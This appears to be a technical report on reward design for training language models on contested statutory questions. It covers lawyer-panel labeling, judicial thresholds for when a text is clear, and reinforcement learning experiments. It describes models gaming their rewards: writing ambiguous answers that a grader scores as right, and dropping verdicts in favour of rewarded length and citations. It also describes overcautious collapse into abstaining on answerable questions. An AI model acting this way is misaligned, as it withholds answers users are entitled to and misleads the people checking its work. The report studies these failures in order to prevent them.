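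The dataset's creators edited the statutes to be self-contained and unambiguous, so when two answers in this experiment conflict, at least one is wrong, and the taxpayer can get the correct answer by paying a professional. In a contested case, the taxpayer might pay the $270 for an opinion that another professional would reject. Abstention is then less useful to the user, which is a reason to lower the threshold for answering or to have the model explain the competing readings when it abstains.

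### How much doubt makes a statute unclear to a judge

The consequences of an error don't determine the label threshold in the same way, because "unsettled" is a claim about the law. A £5,000 fine calls for more caution than a £50 fine, but the word "vehicle" is equally unclear under both. Judges have long had to decide when a text is unclear, so their practice is a natural place to look for a cut-off.

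Brett Kavanaugh, then a federal appeals judge, argued in his 2016 review "Fixing Statutory Interpretation" that judges have no reliable way to decide whether a statute is clear. Blackman (2016), in *Kavanaugh*, quotes his complaint that they often can't make that decision in a "settled, principled, or evenhanded way". In *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, Kavanaugh (2018) said that he probably treated a text as clear if the arguments favoured one reading by about 65 to 35 or 60 to 40, while some of his colleagues seemed to require 90 to 10. No case or canon establishes which threshold is right. Even if judges agreed on 80 to 20, he added, they would have no way to tell whether a particular text met that standard.

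A panel of lawyers partly solves the second problem, since anyone can count votes. But the judges' percentages describe how strongly one person favours a reading, so a developer can't use them as vote shares. The ten lawyers who were each 60% sure of "yes" would all find the by-law ambiguous under a 90-to-10 rule, although their vote was unanimous. To apply a standard like Kavanaugh's, the developer has to ask each lawyer how confident they are.

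Disagreement about whether a statute is ambiguous can also lead a court to reject the reading all its judges prefer. Kavanaugh (2017), in *Two Challenges for the Judge as Umpire*, imagined three judges reviewing a government agency's rule under the *Chevron* doctrine, which told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. One judge finds the statute clear and rules against the agency. The other two may agree with her about the best reading, but they find the statute ambiguous and defer, so the agency wins although no judge thought its reading was better. Something similar can happen when lawyers may vote "unsettled". If four vote "no" and six lean toward "no" but vote "unsettled", the majority label is "unsettled" even though all ten lean the same way.

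Kavanaugh's solution was to stop using ambiguity as a trigger in most cases and look for the best reading. The Supreme Court ended one such use in *Loper Bright* (2024), which overruled *Chevron* and told courts to interpret statutes using their independent judgment. The decision didn't make any statute clearer, and in comments on Federal Tax Procedure's *Statutory Interpretation as a Continuum and Equipoise in the Continuum* (2025), Jack Townsend asks what a court should now do if it finds two readings equally good. He also doubts that anybody can tell 51 to 49 from an even split, and suggests a band of ambiguity that might extend to 55 to 45, 60 to 40 or 67 to 33.

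*How Clear is "Clear"?*, an article written while *Chevron* was still in force, defends the varying standards on the ground that "clear" means clear enough for the purpose at hand, so the required clarity should change from one doctrine to another. Some doctrines direct a court to the safer choice when it can't determine what a statute means, and their thresholds should depend on which mistake is worse. This is close to the reasoning behind Chow's rule. If this is right, a developer shouldn't look for one correct percentage in judicial practice, because judges' thresholds serve purposes that may not apply to a dataset.

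The article also addresses the worry that judges will manipulate a clarity threshold. A judge who can exaggerate a text's clarity can just as easily claim that a slightly unlikely reading is "more likely than not". Likewise, a developer who drops the "unsettled" label and records majority verdicts still has a sharp cut-off at half the votes.

The rule of lenity is one of these cautious doctrines. Shadgett (2022) describes it as a canon of strict construction for criminal statutes, and discusses both its use as a tiebreaker and a proposed stronger version that would require a clear statement from the legislature. If lenity applies to the park ban, a court that finds the arguments on the toy car evenly balanced must rule for the defendant, so a lawyer could reasonably answer "no" instead of "unsettled". The labeling instructions therefore need to specify whether lawyers should apply lenity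 before they vote. Otherwise some will record the doubt about "vehicle" and others will record how a court would resolve it.

A different legal standard avoids percentages. In *Harrington v. Richter* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a federal court can't overturn a state court's rejection of a prisoner's claim as long as "fairminded jurists could disagree" about whether the state court was right. A single well-argued dissent might meet this standard, while four dissents based on a misread definition would not. The standard fits better than a vote count with the definition of "unsettled" as having at least two supported readings. But whoever decides which jurists count as fair-minded can be biased in the same way as an adjudicator.

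All of these standards are used in courts that must reach a verdict, so a judge who finds a statute ambiguous moves on to other evidence or a tiebreaker. Labeling a case "unsettled" leaves the training example without a verdict, so a developer has reason to require more doubt before using that label than a judge would require before consulting the legislative history.

### Margin, entropy or an interval

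If the developer does use votes, the simplest trigger is the margin, the difference between the two vote shares. Another is entropy, the measure of disagreement that He and colleagues used for their panel of models. A third accounts for the panel's size by estimating how the whole profession would vote. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least 80% of competent lawyers would agree on a verdict, using the same uniform prior as the earlier intervals.

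| Vote | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Chance that at least 80% of lawyers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 91% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 68% |
| 8 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 38% |
| 7 to 3 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 16% |
| 6 to 4 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 5% |
| 5 to 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 2% |

With two possible answers, a margin below 0.6 and an entropy above 0.72 pick out the same cases, and the margin is easier to explain to the lawyers.

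Margin and entropy can rank cases differently when there are three possible answers. Suppose lawyers choose among three readings of "vehicle", and they split 60, 20 and 20 percent on one case and 55, 45 and 0 percent on another. The first case is closer to settled by margin, since the gap between its top two readings is larger (0.40 against 0.10), but more divided by entropy (1.37 against 0.99). The margin is more useful if the developer wants to know whether the leading reading is secure, while entropy also reflects how many rival readings there are.

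Neither measure is reliable until the developer has checked which readings lead to the same verdict. Townsend gives an example in which a court has 37% confidence in one reading, 33% in a second and 30% in a third. If the second and third would both let the scooter into the park, the court has 63% confidence that the scooter is allowed, even though the single most likely reading would ban it.

An interval is a better guide to what the panel has established, but a strict rule based on it produces too many abstentions. Suppose the developer gives a case a verdict only if the whole 95% interval for the profession's vote share lies above 0.8 or below 0.2. If all ten lawyers on a panel vote "yes", the interval runs from 0.72 to 1.00, so even the car would be "unsettled". A unanimous panel would need 16 lawyers to meet the requirement.

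The opposite rule labels a case "unsettled" only if the whole interval lies between 0.2 and 0.8. With ten lawyers, only a five-to-five vote qualifies. The scooter's interval runs from 0.39 to 0.89, so the vote doesn't establish whether the case is settled. If 35 of 50 lawyers said "yes", the interval would still just reach 0.8. With roughly a hundred lawyers voting in the same proportion, the upper end would fall to about 0.78.

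Intervals therefore work best with a temporary third category, "not enough votes". The developer can send these cases to more lawyers, or keep the vote share as a soft target and leave the unsettled label blank. Labeling them all "unsettled" would mistake the developer's lack of information about lawyers' views for uncertainty in the law.

### One changed vote

Suppose a verdict requires eight votes out of ten. At seven to three, the scooter is labeled "unsettled". If one dissenter changes her mind, the vote is eight to two and the label becomes "yes", although the by-law and the arguments are the same. The same change moves the soft target only from 0.7 to 0.8.

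This matters because many cases fall near the cut-off by chance. The table shows how often a random panel of ten would produce each label.

| Share of the profession that would say "yes" | "Yes" | "Unsettled" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.5% | 89.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | 38.3% | 61.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 67.8% | 32.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.95 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

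If 70% of lawyers would say "yes", two independent panels of ten would give the case different labels about 47% of the time. Across a thousand such cases, a panel would label about 383 "yes" and 616 "unsettled", with no legal difference between the two groups. Raising the cut-off to nine votes would label more of these cases "unsettled", but it would also increase how often a random panel mislabels a case as "unsettled" when 90% of lawyers agree, from 7% to 26%.

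A second round of voting helps somewhat. Suppose the developer adds ten lawyers whenever the first vote is seven to three or eight to two, and then requires 16 "yes" votes out of 20. Cases with 70% support would receive the label "yes" 28% of the time instead of 38%, and those with 90% support would receive it 96% of the time instead of 93%. The second round would add an average of five votes per case at 70% support and two and a half at 90%.

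For the cases that remain close, having an adjudicator read the dissents is probably a better use of money than collecting more votes. If the adjudicator finds that three lawyers have a defensible argument for letting the scooter in, the label can be "unsettled" even if an eighth lawyer joins the majority. The vote then determines which cases the adjudicator examines, and one changed vote no longer decides the label by itself.

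## How rewards for abstaining produce excessive hedging

Once the lawyers have labeled the cases, a developer who uses reinforcement learning has to set the reward for each answer. Suppose the lawyers labeled 30% of the cases "unsettled" and gave the rest a verdict. The model can't distinguish settled cases from unsettled ones, and its verdicts on settled cases are right 65% of the time. An answer that matches the label gets +1. A verdict gets −1 if it is wrong or if the case is unsettled. The developer thinks unnecessary caution is harmless, so answering "unsettled" on a settled case gets 0.

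A model that always answers "unsettled" earns an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 per case. A model that always gives a verdict earns 0.7 × (0.65 − 0.35) − 0.3 = −0.09. Calling every case unsettled, including the ordinary car driven through the park gate, therefore scores higher than always giving a verdict.

### Charging for a false "unsettled"

The obvious correction is to make a false "unsettled" cost something. Let *u* be the share of unsettled cases, *a* the model's accuracy on settled ones and *d* the charge for answering "unsettled" on a settled case. Always abstaining earns *u* − (1 − *u*)*d*, and always giving a verdict earns (1 − *u*)(2*a* − 1) − *u*. Giving verdicts is better if

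*d* > 2*u*/(1 − *u*) − (2*a* − 1).

With the figures above, the charge has to exceed 0.857 − 0.30, or about 0.56. Without a charge, always giving a verdict becomes the better strategy only once the model is right on 93% of settled cases. If more than a third of the cases are unsettled, even perfect accuracy isn't enough.

The formula also applies to a single case if *u* is the model's credence that the case is unsettled. Without a charge, a model with 65% accuracy earns more by abstaining whenever that credence exceeds 13%. Under the cost-based threshold for answering, abstaining earned the same on every question. Here it earns full marks when the label is "unsettled", so a small doubt about whether the law is settled is enough to make abstaining the better choice.

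A more skilled model could do better than either extreme. Suppose it labels 70% of the unsettled cases and 10% of the settled ones as unsettled, and still gets 65% of its other verdicts right.

| Charge for a false "unsettled" | Always abstain | Always give a verdict | Partly able to tell the cases apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.56 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
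| 1 | −0.40 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

Without a penalty, a model that always abstains would raise its average reward only from 0.30 to 0.31 by learning to tell the cases apart. Even a penalty of 0.30 makes learning this worthwhile, although always abstaining still gets a higher reward than always giving a verdict.

### How group-relative training favors abstention

The averages show which strategy earns the most, but the training method affects which one a model actually learns. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method that compares each answer with others to the same question. The program samples several answers from the current model, gives each a reward, and calculates its advantage:

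advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has three wrong verdicts, scored −1 each, and one abstention, scored 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the abstention has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong verdict has an advantage of about −0.58. If the software uses the sample standard deviation, the abstention's advantage is +1.5.

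Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the reward's size. If the abstention had earned −0.9 instead of 0, its advantage would still be +1.73, because it would still be the best answer in the group. A penalty for false abstention therefore has no effect in a group that contains only wrong verdicts and abstentions, unless it is at least as large as the penalty for a wrong verdict. The table shows the abstention's advantage in four groups of answers to a settled case.

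| Other three answers | No charge | Charge of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong | +0.30 | −0.21 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong | −0.30 | −0.74 |
| 3 right | −1.73 | −1.73 |

Without a penalty for abstaining, training encourages the abstention if wrong verdicts outnumber right ones, even when one of the other answers is right. The penalty reverses this in the second row but has no effect in the first. If all four answers are abstentions, they all have an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that always abstains can't unlearn this, because it no longer produces verdicts to compare with its abstentions.

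### Collapse into abstention on factual questions

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, observed this collapse in two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on short factual questions with fixed rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell. With the smallest batches of training questions, Llama soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

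The researchers then sampled eight answers to each question and sorted these groups of eight by the kinds of answers they contained. Among the groups that could affect abstention, the most common type contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always has a positive advantage. So the model was learning to abstain before it had learned which questions it could answer.

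Their remedy, KARL, varies the reward according to the group's answers. If at least one of the eight answers is right, the program treats the question as within the model's knowledge, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. In the second stage, all questions use the new rule.

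The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on test questions from the same source as the training data.

| Training | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Two-level reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed three-level reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
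| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL recovered many of the right answers that the fixed reward had suppressed, but it also produced more wrong ones. For Llama, right answers rose by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 5.2. That is an improvement only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of a right one. For Qwen, the fixed reward did better by its own measure, right answers minus wrong answers, with 6.8 points to KARL's 2.1. Qwen got so few questions right that abstaining on most questions was a sensible response to the reward. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first using a combined score that also penalizes frequent abstention.

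Both stages seem necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the new rule from the start, Llama abstained on 50.0% of the questions and got 36.0% right. When they used only the two-level reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

### Two or three levels of reward

The fixed three-level reward looks better in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the version that Gao and colleagues tested. Wei and colleagues trained the same Llama model on a benchmark of factual questions and gave it retrieved documents. They compared the three-level reward with a two-level one that gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They also varied the reward for abstaining.

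| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-level | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level, −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-level, 0 for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-level, +0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The two-level reward trained the model to guess because it penalized abstentions as much as errors. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points, so the second increase produced mostly unnecessary caution.

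Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. But their main score is right answers minus wrong ones, in which an abstention also counts as 0, so the result partly follows from the choice of score. If an abstention were worth half a right answer, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would come first, with 51.6 points against 49.2.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because in both the fixed reward produces far more abstention when the model is usually wrong. With retrieved documents, Llama was right on nearly half the questions before training, so many groups would have contained right answers that made abstaining look worse. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen without retrieved documents, it abstained on about 66% of questions from the same benchmark and 91% from a much harder one.

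An unreliable checker can have the same effect as a weak model. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge answers. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly and almost none correctly, so it abstained on about 96%. Gao and colleagues also avoid rule-based checkers for factual questions, because the reference answers don't cover every valid wording. If a checker in the statutory example rejected a third of the right verdicts, the model's measured accuracy would fall from 65% to 43%. The model would then earn more by abstaining on every settled case, even if it could identify them all.

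### Small changes in the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining over a wider range. They trained two smaller models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on about 8,000 medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. The second column shows the answer threshold that Chow's rule gives for each reward.

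| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite abstained on 7% of questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.25 and on 78% when it was 0. Before training, it answered about 47% of the questions correctly. That is above the 37.5% accuracy needed for answering to earn more on average than abstaining at −0.25, but below the 50% needed at 0. A model that can barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would be expected to switch from answering almost everything to answering almost nothing. Qwen3 was right on about 67% of the questions before training, and its abstentions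 increased more gradually.

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on every question and earned 0.30, only slightly less than the roughly 0.32 it would have earned with the more selective behavior it learned when the reward was 0. The gap in the statutory example is similarly small, between 0.30 and 0.31. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences between settings may be noise, but the jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be explained that way.

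How often a model abstains before reinforcement learning can matter as much as the reward for abstaining. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never abstained at first. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it abstained on 0% of them, since training can't reinforce an answer that the model doesn't produce. Jha and colleagues trained another copy to write "I don't know" on the problems Granite had got wrong, then applied reinforcement learning with the same reward. That copy abstained on 81.2% of the problems and got only 8.6% right. A developer therefore can't safely copy a reward from another experiment, and has to test several values on the model being trained.

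### Why contested law may behave differently

In all three experiments, every question had a right answer, and an abstention meant that the model lacked the knowledge to answer. A model should abstain less often on such questions as it learns more facts. But learning more law shouldn't make it more likely to give a verdict on the toy car, because the competing readings would remain.

Guessing also succeeds much more often on yes-or-no questions than on open ones such as a person's birthday. If a model guesses "yes" or "no" independently for each of its eight answers, at least one will be right 99.6% of the time. KARL would then treat almost every settled case as one the model can answer, and penalize abstentions by 1. In the statutory example, this is the last row of the first table, where a model that can't tell the cases apart does better by giving a verdict on every case.

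But a model's answers to the same case often aren't independent, as Claude 3.5's consistency on split court decisions showed. Suppose a model misreads a settled case in the same way in every verdict it gives. All the verdicts in the group are then wrong, and KARL rewards any abstention. Abstaining would be reasonable on a factual question, where it means "I don't know", but here it means "the law is unsettled", which is false. The reward would teach the model to call settled law unsettled when it has misread the case.

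Cases labeled "unsettled" also push the model toward abstaining. Every verdict on them earns −1 and every abstention +1, so an abstention has a positive advantage in any group that also contains a verdict. The model is supposed to learn to abstain on the toy car, but if it can't distinguish that case from settled ones, it will abstain more often on those too. None of the experiments included questions on which abstaining was correct because experts disagreed, so they don't measure how strong this effect would be.

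### Losing the verdict to citations and length

A model can also stop giving verdicts without being rewarded for abstaining. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward counted citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and words (0.3), after adjusting each count for what was normal in the untrained model's answers. The reward did not depend on whether the model answered correctly, or answered at all. The instructions required the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

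| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Properly formatted answers | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy, counting a missing answer as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average legal terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. After training, the model gave a properly formatted answer to only about 35 questions, too few to tell whether its legal judgment had changed. It answered only five of a separate set of 84 questions and got one right.

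Sahoo and Shenk point out that the limit on response length, rather than learned evasion, may explain the result. They limited each response to 256 tokens, and the average response in the second half of training was about 250 tokens long. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit. The answer had to come last, so the limit may have cut it off. They suggest retesting the trained model with a higher limit to see whether it eventually gives an answer.

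They also offer a proof that never committing to an answer is the best strategy under such a reward. The proof assumes that adding "Answer: Yes" leaves the rewarded features unchanged. But then the same text earns the same reward with or without a verdict, so omitting the verdict gains nothing. Omitting it is better only if responses with verdicts tend to be shorter, or if the verdict takes up space that could hold more of the rewarded features.

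Even if the length limit caused the entire collapse, a developer who rewards a model for discussing both sides of contested cases could get long explanations that displace verdicts on settled ones in the same way. Sahoo and Shenk recommend putting the answer first and capping the reward for length below what fits in the limit, and both changes are easy to make. They also suggest penalizing a missing answer, by an estimated minimum of 0.5 on their scale. Rewarding correct answers would work too, but the weight would have to be more than about 2 for a bare correct answer to compete with a long response full of citations.

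### Abstention with the full statute supplied

To measure excessive hedging, a developer needs cases with clear answers and all the necessary sources. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, using South Korean fire-safety regulations. Each of its 3,395 multiple-choice questions requires two linked provisions. For example, one provision might set a limit based on a building's floor area, while another defines how to measure that area. The last answer option is that the question can't be answered from the information given.

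When given both provisions, four of the five models abstained on 4.5% to 8.1% of the questions, and GPT-4o abstained on 13.4%. All of these abstentions were mistakes, because the provisions contained the answer. When the researchers withheld the second provision, the abstention rate rose to between 43% and 54% for the four models and 72% for GPT-4o. The models therefore abstained more when a provision was missing, but they still often answered without it.

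On the questions with both provisions, GPT-4o answered 85.2% correctly and 1.3% incorrectly, compared with 86.1% and 9.5% for Qwen3 32B. Chae and colleagues call GPT-4o too conservative, but its caution was justified if a wrong answer is worse than an abstention. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have improved its results.

The models are old, and the researchers hadn't trained any of them with a reward for abstaining. The figures are still a useful baseline for the same kind of test on statutory cases. A developer can measure how often a model abstains on settled cases with full sources before reinforcement learning, then repeat the test during training. If the rate rises from 5% to 40% on the same cases, the model is learning to hedge.

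### Remedies and their costs

Penalizing false abstention is the easiest remedy, because the developer only has to change a number. The right penalty depends on the share of cases that are unsettled. For a model that is right on 65% of settled cases and can't tell which cases are unsettled, the penalty has to exceed 0.20 if 20% of cases are unsettled, 0.56 if 30% are, and 1.03 if 40% are. Requiring nine votes out of ten for a verdict instead of eight raises the share of unsettled cases, so a penalty that was large enough before may become too small. If the penalty is too high, the model will score better by giving verdicts on contested cases as well.

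In GRPO, a moderate penalty for abstaining also works only if the model gets some verdicts right. If the model nearly always misreads a certain kind of settled case, its groups will contain only wrong verdicts and abstentions, and the penalty won't reduce the advantage of abstaining. Before reinforcement learning begins, the developer can train the model on lawyers' explanations of such cases so that at least some of its verdicts are right.

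Another remedy is to give "unsettled" full marks only if the model names the disputed words and cites support for each reading, as the standard for a valid unsettled answer requires. If an unsupported "unsettled" earned −1 on every case, a model that repeated a stock phrase would average −1 instead of 0.30. None of the training experiments described here tested such a requirement.

Having lawyers check the statements would be expensive. Sahoo and Shenk's small training run scored about 15,000 responses, which would take 2,500 hours to check at ten minutes each. A language model could do the grading, but the model in training could learn to exploit it. When Gao and colleagues used a language model to grade answers as right, wrong or abstentions, the model in training learned to write ambiguous answers, which the grader would count as right if they included the correct answer and as abstentions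 otherwise. To prevent this, they first searched for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the remaining answers to the grader. Developers could similarly require a legal model to choose "yes", "no" or "unsettled" in a fixed field before explaining its choice.

Adding a reward for good reasoning won't necessarily help either. In Wei and colleagues' analysis of Llama's answers before training, right answers scored 92% for reasoning and abstentions scored 0%. A grader that scored abstentions this way would discourage valid explanations of why the law is unsettled as well as empty ones. The developer would need to write separate criteria for abstentions and have lawyers check how the grader applies them.

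The third remedy is to change the mix of training cases. If only 10% are unsettled, always giving a verdict earns 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.17, while always abstaining earns 0.10, so giving verdicts is the better strategy even without a penalty for abstaining. But a model trained on this mix may underestimate how often the law is unsettled if a larger share of users' cases are contested.

The settled cases also need to resemble the unsettled ones. If every case about an unusual vehicle is unsettled and every settled case is about an ordinary car, the model can learn to abstain whenever a case involves an unusual vehicle. A better set would pair the toy car with other unusual vehicles on which lawyers agree, such as a ride-on mower that the by-law expressly exempts. Finding or writing these pairs takes lawyers' time, and a panel has to confirm that each supposedly settled case is settled.

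Training on too many easy cases can nearly eliminate abstention. Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions that it already got right about 90% of the time. Even with KARL, the model then abstained on just 0.5% of the test questions and answered 51.0% of them wrongly. Adding too many ordinary cars to a dataset could have the same effect, so some of the added settled cases should be ones that the model still gets wrong.

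## How rewards for correct verdicts produce false certainty

Many training schemes give no reward for abstaining. An answer earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, much like the experiment in which a correctly predicted court order earned 10. Under this reward, a model gains nothing by calling the ordinary car unsettled or by admitting doubt about the scooter or the toy car.

### A reward that ignores doubt

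Suppose the majority label for the scooter is "yes" and a program checks only the verdict. The answers "certainly yes" and "yes, though three lawyers in ten would disagree" both earn a reward of 1. If the developer broke the tie on the toy car with a coin toss, guessing earns 0.5 on average and abstaining earns 0. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes this scheme as a three-level reward with no penalty for errors, under which a model always answers.

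Using individual lawyers' votes as labels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a thousand cases resemble the scooter, and the developer labels each with the verdict of one randomly chosen lawyer, so that about 700 labels say "yes". If a model says "yes" with probability *p*, its average reward is

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*,

which is highest when *p* is 1. A model that says "yes" 70% of the time earns 0.58, while one that always says "yes" earns 0.70. Trained on the same labels with cross-entropy, the model would have learned a probability of 0.7. A developer who trains on soft targets first and then switches to a verdict-only reward can therefore undo what the model learned about disagreement.

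### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models answer questions that they should decline. It includes 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern recent events, omit necessary facts or leave the user's intent unclear. The researchers made some of the maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting the information that came before the final question.

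A language model judged whether each response abstained, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. Caveats and partial answers could count as abstentions, as well as flat refusals. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

The researchers evaluated 20 models, but their best-known result, that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, comes from only two comparisons. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the ordinary chat models they were based on. Both reasoning models had learned mainly by imitating another model's worked solutions, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of rewarding only the verdict.

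Tülu 3, a series of open models, provides a closer test because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Abstention rose in most categories as the model learned from example answers and then from people's preferences. Abstention then fell after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on maths problems and instructions with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the clear-cut reward caused the fall, though they tested only this series.

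The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite final answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better, and sometimes worse, at abstaining. A model could similarly give a fair account of both readings of "vehicle" and then answer "yes" without qualification, since only the final verdict affects the reward. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when given instructions describing when to do so, so training had not entirely removed the ability.

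The models did best on questions with no known answer, the category closest to contested law. But many of those questions concern things that obviously nobody knows, whereas the question of whether a one-sentence by-law covers a toy car looks much like one that has an answer.

### Newer models

Results from 2026 are less uniform. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions for robots. GPT-5.4 abstained less often when it used more reasoning effort, while model size made little difference.

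*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. With the correct answer present, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, while its newer Astra model abstained 63.0% of the time. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. So a model can abstain often and still be poor at recognizing when it should. These results can't show which training rewards produced this behavior.

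Readers can't rely on hedged wording to identify wrong answers either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. When a question left out what it referred to, only 5.7% of the attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. A user who forgot to say whether she was riding the scooter might get an answer based on the unstated assumption that she was.

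### Predicting how people disagree

A model that rarely abstains might still be able to predict that people will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni and colleagues asked models to estimate the share of people who would, for instance, call a post hateful. They compared five sizes of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The data covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers.

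The reasoning models came closer to the true share in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons on the most divisive items, where at least a third of people chose the minority answer. They came closer in 62% on random samples, most of which were less divisive. The harm was therefore concentrated in contested cases, which are the subject of this report.

| Model, on the most divisive items | Average gap from the true share |
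|---|---|
| Ordinary model, answering at once | 26 points |
| Ordinary model, told to reason step by step | 21 points |
| R1 reasoning model | 25 points |

The table averages the published results over the five datasets for prompts without worked examples. Reasoning helped the ordinary models, so thinking at length can't be the whole problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on questions with one checkable answer makes models worse at considering several defensible ones. They read a small sample of responses, and in 85% of them the reasoning model focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way. A model that reasons like this might analyze the park by-law carefully and conclude that all lawyers would read it the same way.

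None of these tasks involved law, and the smaller R1 models were trained on the largest one's solutions instead of with a reward. The results give developers a reason to test how well a model predicts lawyers' votes before and after reasoning training, but developers can't use them to estimate how large any change would be.

### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced, requires the model to state a confidence with every answer. Let *c* be 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and let *q* be the stated probability that it matches. The reward is

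*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The second term is the Brier score. The total reward for a right answer is 1 at 100% confidence and 0.75 at 50%, while for a wrong answer it is −0.25 at 50% and −1 at 100%.

The paper proves that this reward encourages both honest confidence and correct answers. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating *p* as its confidence, because the Brier score is proper. That expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

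The Brier score alone wouldn't have this second property, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic penalty, as in cross-entropy, also fails. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 the model would get for an absurd answer at 0% confidence.

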